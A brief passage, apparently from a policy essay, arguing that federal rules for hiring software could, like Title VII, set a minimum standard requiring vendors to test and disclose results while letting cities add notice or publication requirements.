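National rules can leave room for these local experiments. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, sets a minimum standard and generally allows states to go further. Congress could do the same with hiring software by requiring vendors to test their products and share the results with employers, while letting cities add their own requirements for notice or publication. Companies would still face some differences in local rules, but employers would no longer each have to obtain the basic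 evidence about a vendor's model on their own.
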